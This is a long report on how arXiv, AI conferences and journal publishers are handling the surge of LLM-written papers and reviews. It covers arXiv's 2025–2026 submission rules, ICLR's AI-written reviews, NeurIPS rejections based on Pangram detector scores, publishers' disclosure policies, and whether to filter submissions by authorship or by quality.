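Checking every flag by hand would mean reading 1,100 papers in the first example, which would take 550 hours at half an hour each. The value of the check depends on what the detector gives the editor. An editor can look up a missing link that SciSlop reports, but a prose score includes nothing similar to look up, and eesel AI notes that even Pangram 4's "high" confidence label is not a calibrated probability. With a prose score, the editor has to judge the research itself, preferably before seeing the score.

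Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but told NPR that they could help overwhelmed editors who verify the results. He advises that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." This protects the author's reputation, which matters a great deal if the flag is wrong. But a sound paper is still rejected, and an author who doesn't know about the flag can't challenge it.

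Authors can appeal a flag only if the journal tells them about it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work. This helps authors who used an LLM to polish their own text, since an early draft can show what they wrote before the LLM changed it. It helps people less if they kept no drafts or decide that a dispute isn't worth the trouble. McGraw assured her client that she had written the sample and then let the matter drop. There are therefore likely to be more wrong flags than successful appeals.

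A stricter threshold reduces wrong flags without any extra reading. When Nakajima and Mizuno tightened their 23 detectors until together they flagged about 1 percent of human-written abstracts, the detectors still caught a median of 99.3 percent of rewrites across the versions. But they missed about one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites, up from 1.4 percent. For the invented journal, the stricter threshold would cut wrong flags from about 1,070 to fewer than 100.

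A stricter threshold does much less to protect authors who used an LLM to edit. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only lowered the share of recent LLM-edited abstracts flagged from 85 to 80 percent. A journal can also loosen its standard for flagging text without meaning to. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results.

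Scores are more useful for deciding what to read first. In the first example, an editor who starts with the 1,100 flagged papers will find 650 of the 1,000 slop papers among them, compared with about 110 in a random batch of the same size. Even the weaker detector, which is wrong about most of the papers it flags, finds 270 slop papers in 720, where a random batch would contain 72. The editor can reject the slop after reading it and send the sound papers on to reviewers, so a wrong flag does the author little harm. This works only if the flagged papers come first. If the journal puts them last, 450 sound papers wait longer than the rest, and any paper the editor never reaches is in effect rejected because of its score.

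## What have arXiv and the AI conferences done?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four measures to hold back low-quality papers:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Surveys and position papers in computer science need prior acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference |
| 21 January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field |
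| 14 May 2026 | Authors face a one-year ban for clear evidence of unchecked LLM output |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers per calendar month |

These rules all let authors use an LLM if they report any significant use and take responsibility for everything in the paper. The position paper track at NeurIPS has been stricter. In June 2026, it rejected 178 submissions after running Pangram on all of them.

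### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

A survey summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for a point of view. Neither has to report an experiment, so an LLM can write one without any data. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv as saying that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results, and that the increase in papers was particularly large in computer science. According to The Decoder, arXiv also complained of surveys that were little more than annotated bibliographies, which is roughly what SciSlop's citation isolation measure is meant to detect.

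arXiv's moderators used to accept review articles and position papers in computer science at their discretion. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that a journal or conference must first have accepted such a paper after peer review. Authors must supply proof, and arXiv will probably reject submissions without it. The rule covers only these two types of paper, and only in computer science. 404 Media at first gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science article still under review, but later corrected its story.

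A study from January 2026 found that AI text was more common in review papers than in other papers. But it also found almost six times as many AI-generated papers outside that category, so even perfect enforcement of a rule on review papers would miss about six in seven. This is possible because reviews are a small share of arXiv submissions. For example, if 20 of 100 reviews and 117 of 900 other papers were AI-generated, the rate would be 20 percent for reviews and 13 percent for the rest, but the rest would include nearly six times as many AI-generated papers.

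The rule also passes the work of checking to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are already short of time. Some authors can avoid the rule by posting elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to post their surveys and position papers there and get a DOI immediately.

### An endorsement for newcomers

Until January 2026, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough to submit to arXiv for the first time. Newcomers now need an established arXiv author in their field to endorse them, but people who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to curb fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

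The measure fits Singh's finding that newcomers accounted for most of the rise in submissions. It does less about the trend Boboris reports, in which authors already on arXiv now submit more papers each. They can keep posting in the same section without a new endorsement, even if their later papers are weak.

The rule is also harder on some honest newcomers than on others. A doctoral student in a large research group can ask a supervisor, but someone working alone may have to persuade a stranger. Whether this burden is justified depends on how many fraudulent papers the rule stops, which can't be worked out from the monthly totals. Submissions kept growing after January, though they might have grown faster without the rule.

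### A one-year ban for unchecked AI output

Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban on X on 14 May 2026. It applies if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what an LLM had produced. Dietterich wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper". The examples were hallucinated references and LLM comments left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a reminder to replace a table's made-up numbers with real ones.

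Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to identify suspect papers. It also holds back submissions that a quality-assurance tool or a moderator has flagged, and readers can file a complaint about a paper already online. According to Particle News, arXiv bans an author only after a moderator documents the evidence and the section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal.

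This is a sensible use of a detector, because a false alarm should only delay a paper, not suspend its author for a year. Still, the delays could affect many people. Sigurðsson said that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for review had grown even faster, straining both staff and volunteers. Many of the held papers are eventually rejected, but the others are sound enough to post and were delayed unnecessarily. CERN Courier gives no error rate for the algorithm, so it's unclear how common such delays are.

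The conditions for submitting after the year is over seem to depend on the case. Dietterich wrote that a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept any later submission before it could go on arXiv. Two months later, Sigurðsson said this condition applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

The penalty applies to all listed authors, as Economist Writing Every Day notes. arXiv makes an exception for people listed without their permission, which can happen with a fabricated paper. It would also let a large collaboration find and discipline the member responsible, rather than suspend thousands of physicists over one paper. Sigurðsson said that in several cases a member had submitted a paper without the collaboration's approval, or strangers had added the collaboration's name.

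Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubt seems justified, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that most non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban, and announcing a penalty doesn't by itself make them easier to find.

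A dishonest author can easily remove the evidence that triggers a ban by deleting the chatbot's comments and replacing the fake references before submitting. The ban is therefore more likely to affect careless authors, some of whom did real experiments. A year-long ban is a severe penalty for a careless bibliography, but the requirement for clear evidence protects authors whose prose merely sounds machine-written.

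Better software would help, and Sigurðsson said there was no lack of possible tools. But testing a tool and building it into arXiv's systems takes a lot of work, and the tool soon becomes outdated as LLMs improve and authors adapt. Nakajima and Mizuno saw some of their detectors become outdated in the same way.

### Two submissions a month

Before LLMs, one person could write only so many papers, and moderators could restrict the few authors who submitted far more than normal. Boboris said that this practical limit is now "up for debate", so arXiv set the same limit for everybody. Gault (2026) also quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", "salami papers" (one study sliced into several articles), and dense AI-written papers.

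Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up too much of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, sets out the details:

- The two submissions cover all of arXiv, so an author can't submit two papers in one category and two more in another.
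- A rejected paper still counts, because moderators have spent time on it.
- A paper that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count.
- Only the person who submits the paper uses up a slot. If one of five co-authors submits it, the other four keep both of theirs.
- Nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024.
- Conference deadlines are no exception, and arXiv advises authors to plan ahead.

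Revised versions of a paper fall under a separate limit, which allows one a week after the fifth version.

In October 2026, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, a record according to Times Higher Education and 4.4 percent more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1 percent, from 1,345 to 1,360. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors could not have inflated the September figure by submitting early.

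If everyone kept to the limit, at least 21,000 different people must have submitted papers in October. With that many submitters, restricting the busiest ones can't reduce the total by much. If 300 people had each been submitting eight papers a month, the limit would remove six from each, or 1,800 in total, about 4.5 percent of September's submissions. At the previous year's pace, monthly submissions would grow by that many in little more than a month.

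The cap didn't reverse the growth, but that doesn't mean it failed. Its stated purpose was to divide the moderators' time more fairly, and 1,800 weak papers could take up far more than 4.5 percent of that time. Waiting times and the number of support tickets would measure its success better than the monthly total.

### Objections to the cap

Avasthi objects that the number of papers arXiv posts now depends on how many hours volunteers have rather than on how much research people have done. Avasthi thinks scientists who use AI and automated laboratories will reach the limit first, because they can get from a question to a result in days. The cap would also delay a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work, or a student who wants to post thesis chapters.

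The laboratory can easily split the submissions between two of its members. A student who is the sole author of five chapters cannot do this and needs three calendar months to submit them all. Both will probably find this irritating rather than harmful, unless they need the preprints for a job application or want to show they had a result first.

telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to stay under the cap by having different co-authors submit their papers, and Avasthi points out that paper mills, which the cap is meant to stop, can do the same. A mill with 20 accounts could submit 40 papers a month. The January rule makes this harder because each new account needs an endorsement, but a mill whose customers already have accounts doesn't need new ones.

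Avasthi also argues that if a small proportion of authors cause the problem, arXiv should restrict them. arXiv used to do so, but the decision was up to individual moderators. With a uniform limit, moderators don't have to judge each case, and an author can't accuse them of bias. But the limit also treats someone with three careful papers the same as someone with three worthless ones.

Counting rejected papers toward the monthly allowance may be the least fair part of the policy. If a moderator wrongly rejects a sound paper, it stays off arXiv and the author loses half of that month's allowance. Avasthi expects researchers to hold back unusual work rather than risk this. She would rather see incomplete results, failed experiments and single figures go online early, while arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared."

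Avasthi would instead give faster treatment to papers that come with data, code and a record of how the authors did the work, and would have software check whether the methods support the claims. Asking for data would at least expose made-up results, but it wouldn't separate AI-generated research from human research, because a system such as FARS produces result files automatically. Software isn't ready to replace moderators either, if SciSlop's results on single papers are a guide.

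arXiv's answer is that the cap is a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what rate of submission is reasonable for authors who use AI. Avasthi replies that it has set no conditions for lifting the limit. Not everyone wants it lifted, and Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, takes the side of slower publishing.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR

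The conference ICLR 2026 had a problem with AI-generated text in its reviews as well as its papers. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University had submitted a paper, suspected that AI had written some of its reviews, and asked for help on social media. The AI-detection company Pangram offered to investigate, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

Pangram ran its detector on all the papers and reviews. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company also tested the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT, and reported that it mistook none of them for fully AI-generated text. The detector classed 61 percent of the submitted papers as mostly human-written and 9 percent as more than half AI-generated. The organisers had already rejected some fully AI-generated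 papers, so the second figure was probably a little higher among the original submissions.

arXiv's rule for surveys relies on peer review, but if an LLM wrote the review and nobody read the paper carefully, acceptance by a conference is weaker evidence of the paper's quality.

The ICLR organisers didn't discard reviews based on their Pangram scores. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, they hold reviewers responsible for false claims, hallucinated references and other signs of careless LLM use. Under a policy ICLR had announced earlier, penalties can include desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers. Area chairs, who are senior organisers, examine problem cases, and authors can report very bad reviews in confidence.

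This approach spares a reviewer who read the paper closely and used an LLM to improve the wording. It also gives the accused reviewer something specific to answer, such as a sentence that misdescribes the paper. But a bland review that would fit almost any paper may contain no false claim, and authors have little reason to report one that is favourable. This gap is more serious because Emi found that AI involvement went with higher scores.

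### NeurIPS rejects papers by detector score

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, where authors argue for a view about AI research, allowed AI in the research but required people to write the paper, with AI limited to copy-editing and similarly minor changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI, and reviewers had to promise not to use it to write their reviews. The main conference has a different policy.

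In a statement on the rejections, NeurIPS (2026) explained that AI text can be fluent and still depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it. Some authors may have verified every line, but a reviewer can't tell them apart from authors who verified nothing. The track's chairs also saw little benefit in letting an LLM write this type of paper, whose value lies in its argument.

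They first scanned the submissions with Pangram 3.3.2 at its normal settings. The program divided each paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flagged a window if it estimated the probability of AI text at more than 0.75. A paper's score was the percentage of its windows that Pangram flagged. For comparison, they also scanned papers from the track's previous year, from NeurIPS's datasets track and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

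| Pangram score | Position papers, 2025 | Position papers, 2026 | Datasets track, 2025 | Datasets track, 2026 | FAccT, 2022 | FAccT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 28.5% | 70.5% | 5.6% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% or more | 11.9% | 42.7% | 0.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 8.2% | 28.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Papers scanned | 536 | 971 | 996 | 996 | 159 | 204 |

AI use rose steeply in both NeurIPS tracks but was much higher in position papers. arXiv's 2025 rule may have contributed, because computer scientists now need a conference or journal to accept a position paper before they can post it there. The FAccT figures come from accepted papers, so they may be lower than they would be for all submissions.

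### How NeurIPS tested the detector

The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a whole 300-word window when an LLM had written only part of it, so they tested smaller windows on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With windows of about 100 words, all ten papers scored at least 70 percent and seven scored at least 90 percent. With windows of about 50 words, none reached 90 percent. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, which reduced the share of submissions scoring at least 90 percent from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

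They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 alter or replace it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, such as proofreading, but flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage when GPT-5.5 completed only the last 20 percent or less.

These tests make it unlikely that most of the rejected papers were human-written, but they are too small to rule out a fair number of mistakes. Even with no false alarms in ten passages, the true false-alarm rate for a given type of edit could still be about one in four. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by contrast, Pangram flagged most of the older abstracts that an LLM had edited, though that study used a lower threshold and asked the LLM for more than light corrections.

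The 159 FAccT papers from 2022 are better evidence about text without any AI editing. None scored 50 percent or higher, so the false-positive rate is at most about 2 percent, or 18 of the 969 submissions. The true number of false positives is probably much smaller, because most of the NeurIPS rejections required a score of at least 80 percent.

### Thresholds and appeals

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

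| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above the threshold, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors said they had not used AI, or did not declare any use | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to under 90% | None | 123 | Authors had to provide evidence by 15 June or face rejection |

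The first three groups total 178 papers, or 18.4 percent of submissions, and authors normally could not appeal these rejections. NeurIPS doesn't mention anyone reading the papers before rejecting them. The only human checks it describes are testing the detector and examining authors' declarations and submission patterns.

The further conditions can penalise people for what their co-authors did. If a paper scored 85 percent, its authors could normally present evidence, but they all lost that opportunity if one of them had another paper desk-rejected, even though their shared paper was no more suspicious.

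Authors who could appeal had to provide an online version history of the paper and identify a draft from before the AI edits, another from just after the largest edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the LLM had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence.

Drafts are much better evidence than a second detector score, because they can show where an argument came from. But authors had agreed to a policy that asked them only to declare their AI use, not to keep drafts. Someone who wrote in a single file on a laptop might have nothing to send. The requirement is even more awkward for someone who didn't use AI, because they would have no AI edits to identify.

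The boundary between editing and writing was also hard to draw. The chairs classed heavy line editing, translation and reorganising an author's own argument as borderline. In her post against the arXiv cap, for example, Avasthi discloses that Claude organised her complaints into a draft, which she then disputed and revised. The opinions are hers, but much of the wording may be Claude's, and a detector score can't settle whether that counts as a peripheral change.

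A Reddit user whose paper was rejected over a high Pangram score started a wider argument. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports complaints about circular reasoning, false positives and the fairness of relying on a closed-source program. The charge of circularity is partly right, since the chairs used Pangram's scores first to show that AI use was widespread and then to decide which papers had broken the rule. The tests on FAccT papers and on text by ChatGPT and GPT-5.5 partly answer the charge, because the chairs knew where that text came from. These tests don't help an individual author who has been given a score and can't appeal.

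The chairs placed the burden of proof on authors, arguing that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of distinguishing more finely between responsible and irresponsible AI use. They expect version histories to become a normal requirement in future years. Authors would then know in advance to keep their drafts, but organisers would need people to read them. An AI agent that writes a paper over several days could also leave a version history.

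## Where are journal editors drawing the line?

Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest journal publishers, agree that an AI system can't be an author and that people are responsible for everything in a paper. They differ on how much AI help authors must declare, which figures can be made with AI and whether reviewers may upload a manuscript to an AI tool. Neither publisher's rules set a maximum AI detector score, unlike those of the NeurIPS position paper track.

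### The publishers' rules

Many journals also follow two advisory bodies. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors on suspected misconduct, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals. Less than three months after ChatGPT came out, COPE (2023) objected to AI authors because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. A tool also isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, with separate rules in *Use of AI by Authors*, *Use of AI by Reviewers* and *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*.

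The table compares these with Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (updated June 2026) and two Springer Nature documents, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) and *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*.

| | COPE | ICMJE | Elsevier | Springer Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as author | No | No | No | No |
| AI help with the text | Authors are liable for the result | Grammar correction is generally fine; for generated content, it depends on the context | Yes for structure and language; no for whole sections without a real contribution from the author | Yes for polishing; with caution for extensive copy editing; no for whole manuscripts |
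| AI images | Authors must disclose them | Authors must disclose them | Yes for concept diagrams; only from real data for charts; no for primary images such as microscopy | Generally no, with a few exceptions |
| Where authors disclose | Methods or a similar section | Cover letter and paper | Separate statement, but not for basic grammar and spelling | Separate declaration, including for copy editing |
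| Reviewers' use of AI | No rule in the 2023 statement | Only as the journal's policy allows, with disclosure | For wording and background searches, without uploading the manuscript | Secure tools only, and never to replace the reviewer's judgement |

Springer Nature sorts uses of AI by risk into green, amber and red. Authors may ask an LLM to stress-test a research question (green). They may ask it to recommend a statistical test if a human checks the output and they disclose the use (amber). They may not present its hypotheses or conclusions as their own (red). *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023) had drawn a similar distinction between using AI to support an author's work and using it to replace that work.

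The boundaries are hard to apply to actual text. Springer Nature classes refining the language as green and "extensive copy editing" as amber, but doesn't define how many changes make copy editing extensive. A prose detector can't help much, because its score is a poor measure of how much an LLM contributed.

Disclosure rules also vary between publishers and over time. Elsevier requires no statement if an LLM only corrects an author's spelling, but requires one if it substantially changes the sentence structure or reorganises part of the text. Springer Nature now wants authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, which an earlier version of its policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted, so authors who remember that version could break the current rule unknowingly.

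Elsevier also tells authors to keep a record of the tools they used, for example by saving prompts, outputs and tracked changes, in case an editor asks for it. Such advice would have helped the NeurIPS authors who had to produce a version history, if they had received it before they started writing.

Elsevier's strictest image rule is meant to prevent fabricated data, such as an AI-generated microscope picture. An AI-generated flow chart only illustrates a process. Springer Nature's general ban on AI images is based partly on copyright, so it covers scientific illustrations as well as photographs, though not flow charts or simple graphs. An AI-drawn schematic of a concept might therefore be acceptable to Elsevier but not to Springer Nature.

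Elsevier and Springer Nature both want reviewers to keep unpublished work confidential. Elsevier tells them not to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, even one described as private. Springer Nature accepts limited use of manuscript content in secure or institutionally approved tools. An Oxford University Press journal quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* doesn't let reviewers or editors use AI at all when evaluating manuscripts.

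Confidentiality also limits who can run a detector. Springer Nature warns that some detectors keep uploaded texts and train on them. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. A reviewer who suspects AI writing therefore shouldn't paste the manuscript into a free online detector. A publisher, however, can negotiate privacy terms with a detector company and scan every paper at submission.

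### What happens when an author says nothing?

Authors who hide AI use can face severe penalties. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. According to Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement*, COPE lists undisclosed AI use among the kinds of misrepresentation for which journals should retract a paper.

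Editors first need to establish that an author used AI without disclosing it, and they have had little guidance on how. At a COPE forum in 2025, editors were unsure what to do about suspected but undisclosed AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) noted that no uniform, formal guidance existed and recommended handling such cases like other unproven integrity concerns.

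Editors consulted for Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) had similar doubts. One thought it was becoming impossible to tell where a text came from, and added that a machine had written part of that comment. Another objected to a draft rule that would have punished reviewers "suspected of using" AI, and wanted it to apply only to those "found to be using" it. The change would protect innocent reviewers but make the rule very hard to enforce against anyone who denied using AI.

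Disclosing AI use doesn't excuse other misconduct. John Benjamins' *AI Policy* (2026), updated on 26 November, says that faking data is unethical even if the author declares that an AI tool did it.

### What the cancer association found

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared its authors' use of AI with its rules. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale analysed abstracts, methods sections and reviewers' comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. They expected authors to use AI most in abstracts, and had noticed that methods sections could cause false alarms. The submission system stored both sections as plain text, so they didn't have to extract them from PDFs.

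| Text | Flagged, January 2021 to September 2022 | Flagged, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) |
| Methods sections | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |
| Reviewers' comments | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) |

The first column covers the period before ChatGPT, so its flags are almost certainly mistakes. At the same error rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. But the detector, Pangram, couldn't distinguish abstracts written by an LLM from those it had translated or edited. The 23 percent therefore measures AI involvement in the wording, and probably includes many abstracts by researchers who did their own work.

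AI use ranged from 12 percent of abstracts at one journal to 33 percent at another. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely to use it as other authors. Submissions with AI-generated text were more likely to be desk-rejected, regardless of where the authors worked. A comment on Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* quotes *Nature* as reporting that the rejection rate was twice as high for flagged abstracts in 2025. As at *Organization Science*, the higher rejection rate doesn't show that AI made the papers worse.

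The association required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25 percent did, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). The report's wording leaves some doubt about which authors the percentage covers. If it covers those who submitted the abstracts flagged in 2024, more than 2,000 of those abstracts had no disclosure, far more than false positives could explain.

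Reviewers didn't follow the rules much better. In late 2023 the journals banned generative AI in peer review, and the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the final quarter of that year. That is a drop of 26 percent, though Evanko and Di Natale describe it as more than half. The number then started rising again. They conclude that journal policies can have a limited impact.

The association has since set more specific rules for the abstracts of its 2026 annual meeting. Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by an editing company, explains that authors may use AI to revise or translate text they wrote themselves. If AI produces new text, they must disclose this in a sentence at the end of the abstract, and every author must check the finished version. This is fairer to people who write in a second language than a rule against all AI wording.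 But enforcing it requires telling new text from revised text, which the detector couldn't do. The association would have to rely on its authors' word again, or ask for their drafts.

### Why do so few authors disclose?

Some authors may not think light editing counts, and the differing rules give them reason to be confused. Others may expect disclosure to hurt them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other organisations. All ten told authors what to disclose, but they gave reviewers almost no guidance on how to interpret a disclosure. Only Wiley directly stated that disclosed AI use in preparing a manuscript is not grounds for rejection. None of the ten had an appeal or complaint procedure specifically for AI.

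Authors who disclose AI use therefore give a hostile reviewer an argument against the paper, and they would risk little by staying silent unless somebody checked. Other publishers could easily copy Wiley's rule. It would give authors something to cite in a complaint, though a prejudiced reviewer could still find another reason to reject the paper.

### What editors report in late 2026

Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in November that AI makes articles sound better but that "the underlying argument isn't quite there." Ginsparg had given a similar warning about submissions to arXiv.

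Matthew Sag, who helps run two academic roundtables on law, read 60 to 80 submissions in a year. Only one struck him as pure slop, but many others showed signs of AI drafting. Sag (2026) concludes in *The unwritten and the unread* that a paper's contribution becomes harder to evaluate as competent-sounding prose becomes easier to produce.

Kevin Munger's complaint is mainly about enforcement. Three journals sent him suspected AI-generated papers to review. All three required authors to disclose AI use, but in each case the disclosure was missing or, in his view, incomplete. Some of the editors replied that they couldn't act because the company that owned the journal had ruled out formally enforcing its own policy.

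Munger doesn't name the journals, so outsiders can't check what the publishers told them. The publishers might have had a defensible reason, such as not wanting editors to accuse authors because of their style. Still, a disclosure rule that editors aren't allowed to enforce puts honest authors at a disadvantage, and Munger considers this worse than unclear rules.

The number of submissions makes it harder to investigate each one. Editors in applied linguistics and writing studies reported that submissions had doubled or tripled within a year, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026). Some authors also complete all of an editor's requested revisions in a single evening. The education journal *Learning, Media and Technology* expects more than 2,000 submissions this year. In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw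 (2026) criticises the journal's editors for proposing remedies aimed at individual authors when the pressure to publish comes from the academic system.

*Time for Slow Philosophy* explains how that pressure can reward heavy AI use even when editors reject most of the resulting papers. At *Organization Science*, submissions with the most AI writing received invitations to revise at a little over a quarter of the rate for those with the least. If those odds applied to one person, an author who used AI to write four times as many papers would get slightly more invitations than before, while editors and reviewers would have four times as many papers to handle.

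### The case for filtering by authorship

An authorship filter is cheap, needs no specialist, and can be run before anyone reads the paper. Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* calls on publishers to install such tools at submission because reviewers are overburdened volunteers. Munger also thinks it is plausible, in the short run, to put every academic article through Pangram. Journals could then decide how much AI text to accept, whether 100 percent, 25 percent or none.

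Munger adds that if journals don't scan their papers, someone else will. Anybody can download open-access articles and publish a ranking of journals by how much AI text they contain. Richard She's scan of 13 biomedical journals was already a step toward such a ranking.

The objection is that the test is quick because it examines only the wording. At *Organization Science*, a detector would have missed more than half of the papers the editors desk-rejected. Munger's colleague Drew Dimmery also worries that once a detector is part of a journal's bureaucracy, it will stay there even as it becomes less useful. The sharp drops that Nakajima and Mizuno found with some new models suggest he is right to worry.

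The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a better reason to care about authorship. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), he argues that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions because expert authorship is itself evidence that a view is "worth thinking about". Readers can't fully evaluate every argument, so they need some way of choosing which ones to consider. An expert who spends months on a paper has probably dropped several worse ideas along the way, whereas an LLM will write 20 pages in defence of almost any position.

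But the evidence comes from the expert's selection of the idea, not from the typing. A philosopher who considers an argument for a year and then has an LLM write it up has done the same selecting. A prose detector would flag that paper and pass one by an amateur who wrote every word without having read the literature. Authorship also matters less once someone has read the paper closely, because the reader can judge the argument directly. Schwitzgebel's point therefore better supports using authorship to decide what to read first than using it to reject a paper that a specialist has found to be good.

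Authorship also matters for accountability. If a reader finds an error in a published dataset, the journal needs someone who can explain and correct it. A person who had a chatbot write the paper and never understood it can't do that. All the publishers' rules assume that people can take responsibility for AI-assisted text after checking it. An editor who doubts that an author has checked it can ask for the data or ask a few questions about the method, and will learn more from the reply than from a detector score.

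### The case for filtering by quality

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known question in computer science. The proofs show that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

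A journal that rejects all AI-written work would have to reject such a proof or have a person rewrite it first. Peter Singer, a philosopher who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, asks in *why reject the best?* what would be lost by publishing an AI-generated article that meets rigorous standards and discloses its origin.

A philosophy referee quoted in Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) thinks a philosophy paper, like a mathematical proof, is valuable because of what readers come to understand from it, whoever wrote it. The referee hasn't yet faced the difficult case of a good paper that looks AI-written. The suspicious papers so far have been long with little content, or have had other serious faults, so the referee could recommend rejection without mentioning AI.

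Mathematics is an unusually favourable example, though, because readers don't need to trust the author of a proof that a computer has checked. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. But no program can tell from the manuscript of a clinical trial whether the patients existed. In experimental fields, judging quality therefore still depends partly on an honest person who can produce the records.

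Competent but unimportant papers are another difficulty. The political scientist Andy Hall expects that one academic will be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year with AI. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* considers hundreds more realistic and predicts that most will be methodologically sound but not very interesting. A filter that looks for errors would pass them. An editor could still reject them as too minor, but people disagree more about whether a paper is important than about whether a reference exists. A limit on submissions per author, like arXiv's, deals with this problem more directly.

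### Is judging quality too expensive?

An early decision on a paper's quality is valuable even if it takes some reading. Munger estimates that finding reviewers, combining their reports and making a first decision takes an editor about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. The need for someone to read the paper is still the most serious objection to a quality filter, since a filter is meant to save that work.

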